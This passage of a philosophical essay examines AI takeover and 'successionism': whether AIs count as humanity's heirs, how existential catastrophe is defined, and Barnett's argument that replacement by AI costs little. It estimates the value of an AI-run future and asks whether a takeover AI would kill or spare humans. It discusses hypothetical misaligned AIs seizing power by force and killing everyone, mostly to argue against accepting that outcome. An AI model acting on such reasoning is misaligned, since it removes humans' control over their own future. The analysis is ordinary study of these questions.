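|---|---|---|---|---|
| The species | no | no | no | no |
| A line of descent | yes | yes, if learning from our writing counts | yes, on the same condition | no |
| A kind of mind | yes, if uploading preserves the mind | depends on its mind | same as when welcomed | depends on its mind |
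| Holders of certain values | usually | depends on its values | same as when welcomed | depends on its values |
| A community | if the others accept them | yes | no | no, unless both sides agree |

The human species is the easiest group to define, but it excludes uploads, who might remember their childhoods and miss their old bodies. Gradual change also makes its boundary unclear. A person with an artificial heart is clearly still one of us. Moravec thinks engineers could one day replace every part of someone's body and brain, one at a time, while preserving the person. If he is right, it is hard to name the operation after which that person stops being one of us.

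If "we" means anything descended from humans, it includes the uploads and, on a generous reading, the AI, since learning from human writing is a real inheritance. But spam filters also learned from human writing, and hardly anyone would consider them humanity's heirs. The violent takeover doesn't affect whether the AI counts, because descent depends only on where it came from.

*Why I am not a successionist* compares two ways in which chimps might lose their planet. In one, their descendants slowly evolve into humans. In the other, chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over, leaving the chimps with no descendants. An AI from Earth would have none of our genes, like the llamas, but unlike them it would have learned nearly everything it knows from the species it replaced. Whether it is more like the humans or the llamas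 depends on whether inheritance has to be biological.

Sutton's own example fits a takeover better than he intended. He wonders whether we might be like the Neanderthals who gave rise to *Homo sapiens*, but the Neanderthals were close relatives who lived alongside our ancestors and sometimes had children with them. Other people took the Neanderthals' place, though most people outside Africa still get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

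On the third meaning, "we" are conscious, reasoning minds, whatever their origin. An alien AI that can fall in love and grieve then has a better claim to be one of us than an AI from Earth that feels nothing. Some people will find this attractive, but it implies that "we" would have done very well if aliens wiped out humanity and filled the galaxies with their own kind.

It is also hard to say which features of a mind the definition should include. *Alignment and succession* tells a parable about someone who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants. The plastic version has more of each thing the owner likes about the real forest, such as the greenness or the sound of leaves, yet the owner still prefers the real one. The parable illustrates that a list of qualities can leave out something we care about but never thought to write down. A commenter answers that plastic is a poor attempt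 at improvement, and describes a forest of enormous, climbable trees with glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks nothing could improve on the original. But the improved forest sounds good because a person who likes forests designed it, and a misaligned AI need not share our tastes.

Suppose the welcomed AI would have used violence if people had refused. Under the fourth meaning, it and the AI that did use violence either both count as "us" or neither does, because they have exactly the same values. A welcome shows how the humans behaved, but it is only weak evidence of what the AI would have done if refused. If an AI left Earth with values we share but those values later drifted, its descendants would still belong to our line but would no longer be "us" in this sense.

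Only the fifth meaning distinguishes the violent takeover from the peaceful one. It treats "we" as something like citizenship, which depends on the consent of people who already have it. But it is hard to decide whose consent counts. Suppose 80 million people upload themselves, the remaining 8 billion accept them as equals, and the uploads then double in number every year by copying themselves. After seven years there would be about 10 billion uploads, enough to outvote the biological humans on whether to admit a new kind of AI. A community that admits minds able to copy themselves therefore needs a rule other than one vote per copy.

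The usual mistake is to show that machines are "us" in one sense and then rely on another. At the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox that the human spirit would live on because AIs had learned from human text, and that he was therefore okay with humans not surviving. Learning from text makes the AIs our descendants in the second sense at most. "Human spirit" suggests that they also have minds or values like ours, which is a separate question, because an AI could know human writing very well and still not care about humans.

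Some people reject this exercise because they don't identify with distant humans either. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* feels no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilisation, and expects neither to share their values. That view is consistent, and it is a problem for anyone who assumes that our biological descendants will be like us. But a takeover might happen within the lifetime of people the commenter knows, and indifference to humans in the distant future doesn't make those people's deaths easier to accept.

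### Killers, heirs and prejudice

In 1882 sixteen-year-old Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own crime. The judges didn't dispute that he was the grandson.

An AI that takes over by force is in a similar position. It may be a child of human culture, but humans can admit that and still refuse to call it their heir. People don't have to endorse their descendants, even those who have committed no crime. Patel reminds Sutton that the Nazis were human, and that parents who expected their grandchildren to be Nazis would not be reassured by the family connection.

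Calling humans a "precursor" of AI doesn't supply the missing endorsement either, because everything has precursors. Dying stars made the carbon in our bodies, and the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs gave mammals room to spread. In *Mind Children*, Moravec borrows the idea of a "genetic takeover" from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who thought that life might have begun with clay crystals, which organic molecules later replaced. If that theory were true, clay would be our precursor. We would owe it our existence, but we would still have no reason to run the world for clay's sake. Humans are clearly a precursor of AI, but that doesn't determine what either owes the other.

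A defender of the machines could say that guilt doesn't last forever. Most people alive today have conquerors somewhere in their ancestry, and we don't treat them as criminals. A machine that starts up near a distant star a million years after the takeover has killed nobody. That seems like a good reason not to punish the later machines. But after most human conquests, some of the conquered survived, and their descendants could eventually make peace with the conquerors' descendants. If every human dies, nobody will be left to accept the machines on humanity's behalf.

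Successionists often reply that reserving "we" for biological humans is a prejudice like racism. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. The charge has some merit, because if an AI is conscious, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering just because it runs on silicon. Even Kulveit, who thinks successionism is false and dangerous, considers it unsound to flatly deny that AIs could matter morally.

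But leaving someone out of "we" doesn't require ignoring their interests. A Norwegian can believe that Brazilians matter as much as Norwegians without thinking that Brazilians are Norwegian or that they may settle in Norway by force. The movements against slavery and for women's rights expanded the group of people whose interests count, without asking anyone already in it to die. An AI that killed humans to make room for better minds would be removing members from that group.

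*Alignment and succession* goes further and argues that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that humans are the best possible use of matter. A commenter objects that an AI could claim the same right and take the whole reachable universe. If everyone may pursue their own goals without justification, the strongest will win. The essay's principle is safer if it covers only a right to keep what one already has. Under that version, a takeover by force is wrong, but there is less reason to object to a gradual one in which people legally sell or hand over control.

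### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The choice of "we" also affects definitions that look technical. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An AI built on Earth appears to count as Earth-originating intelligent life, if a machine can count as life at all. In that case, such life would survive even if the AI killed every human and settled the galaxies. The takeover would then be an existential catastrophe only if it drastically and permanently curtailed that life's potential, which would depend on whether the AI did anything valuable with the galaxies.

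If an AI made by aliens killed everyone on Earth, it would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life. This would be an existential catastrophe even if the newcomers were kinder, wiser and happier than the people they replaced.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. Uploads would qualify. A machine would have to come from us and be a moral agent, which presumably means that it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A paperclip maximiser might understand ethics thoroughly and never act on it, so it arguably wouldn't count. An AI that did respond to moral reasons might count even if it had seized power violently, because Ord's wording doesn't require anyone's consent.

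If our descendants freely and gradually became digital, it would be absurd to call that a catastrophe just because the last biological human had died of old age. Inclusive wording avoids that mistake, but it also allows someone to describe a massacre as a step in humanity's development. Two people can accept Ord's definition and still disagree about whether a takeover was an existential catastrophe, because only one of them counts the machines as humanity.

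Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, surveys the possible definitions in "Concepts of existential catastrophe" (2024). She asks, among other things, whether a catastrophe should be a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, which is the probability-weighted average value of the possible futures. If the best possible future is worth 100 and all others are worth nothing, a 50% chance of the best future before a takeover gives an expected value of 50. If there is then a 2% chance that the machines will eventually build something just as good, the expected value after the takeover is 2.

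Expected value falls by 96%, which is clearly a catastrophe. But if potential means the best that could still happen, and the machines' achievements count as ours, then no potential has been lost, because a future worth 100 is still possible. If the machines are not "us", our potential has fallen from 100 to zero. Under a definition based on potential, then, whether the takeover is a catastrophe depends on whom "we" includes. A definition based on expected value doesn't need the word "we", as long as it counts what happens to everyone, but it does need an estimate of how good the machines' future would be.

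## Weigh replacement by AI against plain extinction

If an asteroid killed everyone, the galaxies would stay empty, at least until some other intelligent species arose. An AI that killed everyone might fill them with machines. If the machines' lives went as well as our descendants' would have gone, the far future would be no worse, although the takeover would still be a catastrophe for the people it killed.

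### The replacement argument

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) uses this difference to answer a well-known case for caution from Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. Settled galaxies could eventually support far more than 10²³ human lives, so anything that blocks settlement would prevent vastly more lives than exist today. On Ord's figures, a year's delay loses only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of 50 million years.

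Barnett denies that this reasoning carries over to AI:

1. Bostrom's argument is about losing all intelligent life that began on Earth, as might happen in a large enough asteroid impact.
2. An AI that killed humanity would presumably keep running.
3. It could go on to build its own civilisation and settle the galaxies.
4. Intelligent life from Earth would still have its long future, with AI in the place that humans might have had. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement.
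5. The loss falls on the 8 billion people alive now, so we should weigh it against what AI could do for those same people.

If the AI still needs human engineers, the second step fails and the galaxies stay as empty as they would after an asteroid impact. Barnett thinks it is extremely unlikely that all intelligence from Earth, including AIs, will die out in the next several decades.

The first step relies on a narrow reading of Bostrom. In his title, "astronomical waste" referred to the value lost through delay, but according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now usually use the phrase for the value lost when an expansion fails or is flawed. Galaxies full of worthless machines would be a flawed expansion, so the argument for caution still applies unless the machines' future is worth a good deal.

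Much policy depends on the fifth step. Barnett would accept a year's delay in AI development if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of risk means 80 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die every year, so if AI could prevent all those deaths, a decade's delay would lead to 600 million deaths that AI could have prevented. By this count, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, 0.075 points would be enough.

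Barnett's earlier post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* cites the economist Chad Jones, who has modelled how much risk people should accept for the wealth AI might bring. If the benefit of extra money declines slowly as people get richer, a one in three chance of extinction can be acceptable. If it declines faster, people should be much more cautious, because even unlimited wealth adds little to a comfortable life. Longer lives could still justify a large risk, since years gained through medicine can be compared directly with years lost in a catastrophe.

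### How much the far future could lose

None of these sums includes the far future. Suppose a future directed by humans would contain 10²³ good lives. Let k be the value of the AI's future as a fraction of that one, so that k is 1 if the two are equally good and 0 if the AI's future is worthless. Let q be the chance that preventing the takeover makes a lasting difference. The expected loss to the far future is then

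(1 − k) × q × 10²³ lives

and it exceeds the loss of the 8 × 10⁹ people now alive unless

(1 − k) × q < 8 × 10⁻¹⁴

If the AI's future is 90% as good as ours and the chance of a lasting difference is 1%, the expected loss is 10²⁰ future lives, about 12 billion times the present population. Barnett therefore has to show more than that the machines' future would be nearly as valuable as ours. If a lasting difference is certain (q = 1), the values of the two futures have to match to about thirteen decimal places before the present deaths become the larger loss.

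The value of k also has to allow for failure. If the machines would do exactly as well as humans but have a one in ten chance of breaking down before they leave the solar system, k is 0.9. (Humans might fail too, so k really compares two risky futures.)

Barnett could answer that we have no idea which future would be better. If k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it averages 1 and the expected loss to the far future is zero. Barnett takes roughly this line in an earlier post, where he describes work on aligning AI as "plausibly approximately neutral" for a total utilitarian, someone who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, whoever has it.

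A small change in the odds would upset that balance. If the chance of the worse value rises from 50% to 50.1%, the average falls to 0.999, and the expected loss is again 10²⁰ lives multiplied by q. A tilt the other way would matter just as much. If k averaged 1.001, then by the same calculation it would be better to let an AI kill everyone. The earlier post accepts that utilitarianism could favour this if AIs turned resources into wellbeing more efficiently than humans do. Most people would refuse, which suggests that they don't decide such questions only by adding up future lives.

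Some of them care about the human species for its own sake. For them, a galaxy of happy machines doesn't make up for the end of humanity, so k is low whatever the machines feel. Barnett calls this view speciesist, and in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he also describes the preference for human values over AI values as largely arbitrary from an impartial perspective. But people can be impartial about who benefits and still care about what happens. Someone who cares equally about humans, aliens and machines still has a reason to prefer a galaxy full of friendships to one full of paperclips.

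### Whether the difference would last

Barnett has a better case for a low q. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years, even with plenty of data, so nobody can credibly predict the effects of an AI policy over billions of years. Anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future has to show that the delay would permanently improve that future, not just postpone AI control. Human values change with every generation. Even if the first powerful AIs share our values, their successors may not, so minds with values alien to ours might settle the stars whether or not we prevent the first takeover.

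One critic compares this argument to telling a ten-year-old in the path of a car that her life isn't at stake, since she will be a different person in twenty years. A defender would compare us instead to a ninety-year-old, who has little time left even if the car misses her. How much we stand to lose depends on how soon the drift would happen.

The stakes would be small only if human values lost their influence quickly. Suppose they guide the future for 10,000 years and then vanish completely. By then, craft travelling at half the speed of light could have reached at least a hundred million stars, up to 5,000 light years away. If only a thousand people had lived around each star, that would be 100 billion lives, about twelve times the present population. An AI takeover that led to nothing of value would prevent all of those lives. The present generation would be the larger part of the loss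 only if our values lost their influence within a few centuries, before people had settled many stars.

The drift might also never happen, because an AI that controls every launch might lock in its goals, and humans who kept control of AI might do the same. If there is at least a 1% chance that whoever wins this century fixes the goals of the far future, q is at least 0.01. The two futures would then have to match to within about one part in a hundred billion for the present deaths to matter more.

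Value drift under human direction may also be much less destructive than a takeover. People whose values change as they grow richer and wiser usually keep some of what their ancestors cared about. An AI that companies trained to predict text or raise profits, and that then took over, might keep none of it.

Barnett agrees that deflecting a giant asteroid would predictably make it more likely that life from Earth spreads through space. So he rejects forecasts about which minds will run the far future, but not every forecast about it. If an AI can lock in its goals, a takeover might be as permanent as an asteroid impact.

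### What an AI future would be worth

Estimates of k range from below zero to above one. Soares puts it close to zero for the AIs he thinks developers are on course to build. He hopes people will one day explore the galaxies with digital friends whose joys and desires differ from ours, but he expects a misaligned superintelligence to fill space with something dull and repetitive, such as tiny molecular shapes that happen to satisfy a goal it picked up in training.

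Soares also doubts that such an AI would feel anything. He imagines a time machine that performs random actions, checks whether the universe has filled with paperclips, and resets time if it hasn't. Eventually it performs actions that produce probes, factories and defences, although it never thinks or feels. So in principle, achieving something very difficult doesn't require experience. He believes that human consciousness is largely an accident of our evolution, and is about 90% confident that fewer than one in a hundred independently built superintelligences would have it. But the time machine shows only that powerful unconscious systems are conceivable. A real AI has to plan with limited computing power, and nobody knows whether the most efficient way to do that involves consciousness.

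Bostrom imagines a society that is very rich, technologically advanced and more complex than anything on Earth today, but in which nobody is conscious. He calls it a Disneyland without children. For anyone who values only experiences, k is exactly zero in such a future, whatever the machines achieve.

Barnett thinks this outcome is unlikely. Humans and octopuses are probably both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it may arise in most sophisticated minds. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, which a computer could copy. Barnett adds that an AI trained on human writing will probably learn human ideas about what is worth having, even if training doesn't give it exactly our preferences. And a goal that looks pointless can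 still bring satisfaction, whether it is an AI's wish for another paperclip or a person's wish for a luxury watch, which isn't obviously nobler.

But an AI's own happiness is only part of the value of the future it would create. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes AIs that deserve moral concern from AIs whose plans for the universe we should welcome. A paperclip maximiser might enjoy its work and still turn almost everything it owns into paperclips, creating only as many conscious minds as it needs to run the factories.

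Barnett doubts that humans would do much better. Few people want to fill the universe with happy minds, and the conscious creatures we produce in the largest numbers are animals we raise for food. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own comfort. Conscious minds would then be mainly a by-product of the economy, and an AI economy could produce just as many.

In the discussion of Barnett's earlier post, a commenter objects that people who set out to create good lives could get far more value from a computer than an economy produces by accident. They might also buy computing power cheaply, if everyone else was bidding for status symbols such as land on Earth. Suppose deliberate effort produces a thousand times as much value per unit of resources. If humans devote 1% of their resources to it and the rest produces value only by accident, the total is

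0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99

An AI civilisation that makes no deliberate effort gets 1, so k is about 0.09. If it devotes 0.5% of its resources to creating good lives, k is about 0.55, and at 2%, k is about 1.9. Barnett replies that AIs with human concepts of morality might care more about creating good lives than humans do. That is possible, but the value of the entire future would then depend on the wishes of a small minority, and a training process that has gone wrong can't be relied on to produce that minority.

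Christiano's view lies between those of Soares and Barnett. He finds it as accurate to compare AIs to corporations as to children, the comparison optimists tend to make. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxies maximising some goal descended from profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything. In a 2018 post, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later examined, he guessed that an unaligned AI pursuing its own goals would recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to align it. He added that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%.

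Christiano calls an AI a good successor if handing it the universe is better than accepting a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. He thinks the AI's origins could help it pass this test. A civilisation that evolved in a detailed simulation of Earth might develop love, fairness and curiosity for much the same reasons we did. An AI whose developers only rewarded it for profitable work has no comparable history.

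Christiano would rather build an aligned AI even if an unaligned one would probably be a good successor, because humans could then take their time and still hand over control later. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that the option to decide later is worth less than it appears. People wise enough to recognise that settling space would be harmful, and restrained enough not to do it, would probably have settled it fairly well anyway. The agents who would create the worst futures wouldn't hold back. In their model, where the future's value probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option adds only 0.07.

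The future an AI creates could also be worse than nothing. Pain evolved because it helps animals avoid harm, and an AI might give its worker minds the capacity for pain if that made them more efficient. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that future agents' values are more likely to be unrelated to ours than opposed to them, but that indifference can do enormous damage. Factory farming, for example, comes from a taste for meat, not a wish to hurt animals.

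Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is reducing suffering, fears that humans would do similar damage. In 2013 he estimated about a 70% chance that space settlement by our descendants would do more harm than good. He wasn't sure whether a paperclip maximiser would be better or worse. It would have fewer scruples about creating minds that suffer, but a simple one might make paperclips and hardly any minds.

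If Tomasik is right, the formula can mislead, because k is a ratio. If the human future is worth −1 and the AI's is worth −2, k is 2, which wrongly suggests that the AI's future is twice as good. Comparing the two values directly avoids this error when either future may be bad. In this example, plain extinction, at zero, would be better than both, provided that space stayed empty.

### When others could use the space

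If humanity simply went extinct, aliens could settle the galaxies it never reached. If a disease killed only humans, another species on Earth might also develop technology in the hundreds of millions of years before the planet becomes uninhabitable. An expanding AI would probably prevent both by taking the territory itself.

One calculation of how much this matters starts from an estimate by Lukas Finnveden, which uses the Self-Indication Assumption and therefore assumes a universe with many civilisations. On this estimate, other civilisations will, on average, have taken 95% of the reachable universe before anything from Earth gets there. If nothing expanded from Earth, they would eventually reach about 70% of the remaining 5%, and the rest would stay empty. The calculation assumes that whoever arrives first keeps the territory, that an alien future is worth as much as a human one, and that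 a misaligned AI's future is worth nothing.

Let the part that Earth could win be worth 1 if humans settle it. After plain extinction, aliens use 70% of it, so the loss is 0.3. After an AI takeover, the loss is 1. Preventing the takeover is therefore about 3.3 times as good as preventing plain extinction. The 95% that others have already taken doesn't affect the comparison, because it reduces both losses by the same proportion.

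More generally, let f be the share of the space that others would eventually take if we left it empty, and let a be the value of their future compared with ours. The loss from replacement, divided by the loss from plain extinction, is

(1 − k) / (1 − f × a)

With f at 0.7, the result depends on how one values aliens and AIs:

| Value of aliens' future (a) | Value of AI's future (k) | Loss from plain extinction | Loss from replacement | Ratio |
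|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.53 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Replacement is worse than plain extinction whenever k is less than f × a. If you think the AI's future would be as good as ours, the far future loses no value through replacement, and plain extinction is worse. If you think it would be worthless, replacement is worse if there is any chance that decent aliens could use the space.

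The second row follows from Soares's guess that a third of advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If those AIs settle as much space as the surviving species and do nothing of value with it, aliens' territory is worth at most two thirds as much as ours would be. Soares still expects evolved aliens to use space better than a misaligned AI from Earth would, because evolution may have given them some of the concerns it gave us. But humans are the only advanced species anyone has studied, so this is little more than a hunch.

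The factor of three also depends heavily on how crowded the universe is. If others would take only a tenth of the space we left empty, f would be 0.1 and the top row's ratio would fall to 1.1.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider what the same possibility means for people who disagree about humanity's prospects. They think that our considered values probably resemble those of future humans more than those of other civilisations. A pessimist might therefore value human settlement of space at −1 and alien settlement at −1.5. If space would otherwise stay empty, human survival is worse than extinction by 1. But if there is a 50% chance that aliens will settle it instead, extinction is worth −0.75, and survival is worse by only 0.25.

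An optimist who values human settlement at 1 and alien settlement at 0.5 changes their estimate less. Once aliens are counted, extinction is worth 0.25, so the benefit of survival falls from 1 to 0.75. Someone evenly split between the two views, who used to see survival as neutral, should now value it at 0.25. Accounting for aliens therefore makes preventing plain extinction look better to someone who was undecided and slightly worse to the optimist.

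A misaligned AI gives the pessimist an even stronger reason to act, because it would probably settle space and might create vast numbers of digital minds without caring how they felt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that nearly every moral view would prefer settlement guided by human values. Tomasik is a partial exception because of his doubts about paperclip maximisers. Someone who is unsure whether humanity should spread can therefore still have good reason to prevent an AI from spreading.

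### If the AI spares Earth

An AI that took over could also fill the galaxies with machines and leave people alive. Whether to expect this depends on how it would weigh the very small loss from sparing them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no concern for humans would kill us almost automatically. It could burn living things for energy, and Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun. People might also build a second superintelligence, and killing them could be easier than watching them forever. Horses became much rarer once cars replaced them, and those that remain are mostly there because some people like horses.

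Christiano replies that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wildlife, strangers and gods that most of humanity doesn't believe in. An AI might be similarly generous. A commenter adds that assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would also take very little of the AI's resources, which weakens the argument about a second superintelligence.

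In his Redwood Research notes on deaths from a takeover, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI that took over would be about 85% likely to have some small motive to keep people alive. It might care about humans a little, or expect to meet aliens who would pay for living ones. Soares agrees that an AI might sell records of human brains to aliens, but points out that most people would use the word "death" for what happened to those humans before the sale.

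Critics of Greenblatt's estimate object that someone who cares slightly about something doesn't always devote even a few resources to it. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still prefer almost any other use of the resources.

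Three galaxies move out of reach every year, so a month's delay to protect people would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars. That is only one part in 80 billion of the reachable universe. An AI willing to set aside a billionth of its resources for humans could accept a delay eighty times as long. An AI that simply wanted as many paperclips as possible would accept even the month's delay only if it valued human survival more than everything it could make from 25 billion stars.

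Greenblatt considers concern of the first kind fairly natural, though not guaranteed, because even people who try to do the most good probably wouldn't kill a planet's inhabitants to gain one more galaxy. The critics answer that humans are a single example and that AIs develop very differently. They also worry that an AI with a slight interest in humans might want an improved version of us, just as a person who loves wild animals might want to redesign them to suffer less.

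An AI might also kill people for reasons that have little to do with resources. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%, of which roughly 15 percentage points come from industrial expansion, 5 from killing people to win or keep power, and 4 from AIs that actively want to harm people. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely cause. Delaying a few days to spare people makes almost no difference if nobody else is competing for the galaxies, but if two AIs are fighting over them, those days could decide who gets them all. The danger is greatest from AIs that are only slightly stronger than their opponents, since being careful is most likely to make them lose.

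If Earth survived, everyone alive now might live out a full life, and by the replacement argument hardly anything would be lost. Humanity would keep one star out of about 2 × 10²¹. A population of today's size could live on Earth for another billion years. At a century per life, that is 8 × 10¹⁶ people, ten million times the number alive now but less than a millionth of the 10²³ lives that the galaxies could support. Sparing Earth would therefore preserve an enormous future for humans, but most of the loss that concerns Bostrom would remain.

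Soares considers the fate of the galaxies the larger issue, and says he has thought little about whether humans might survive in some corner of them. A critic replies that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die. Anyone who warns them that an AI would almost certainly kill them should therefore have good evidence, even if losing the galaxies would be reason enough to worry.

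An AI's treatment of Earth would also be evidence about what it would do elsewhere. Suppose half of the AIs that take over care about conscious minds and produce futures with a k of 0.9, while the other half produce futures with a k of 0.1. The caring AIs kill everyone in 5% of takeovers and the others in 45%, so the overall chance of extinction is 25%. If everyone dies, there is only a 10% chance that the AI was caring, and the expected value of k falls from 0.5 to 0.18. If the AI spares Earth, the expected value rises to about 0.61. On these numbers, the machines' future is likely to be worth least in the case the replacement argument is about, where an AI has killed everyone although it could have spared them while giving up almost nothing.
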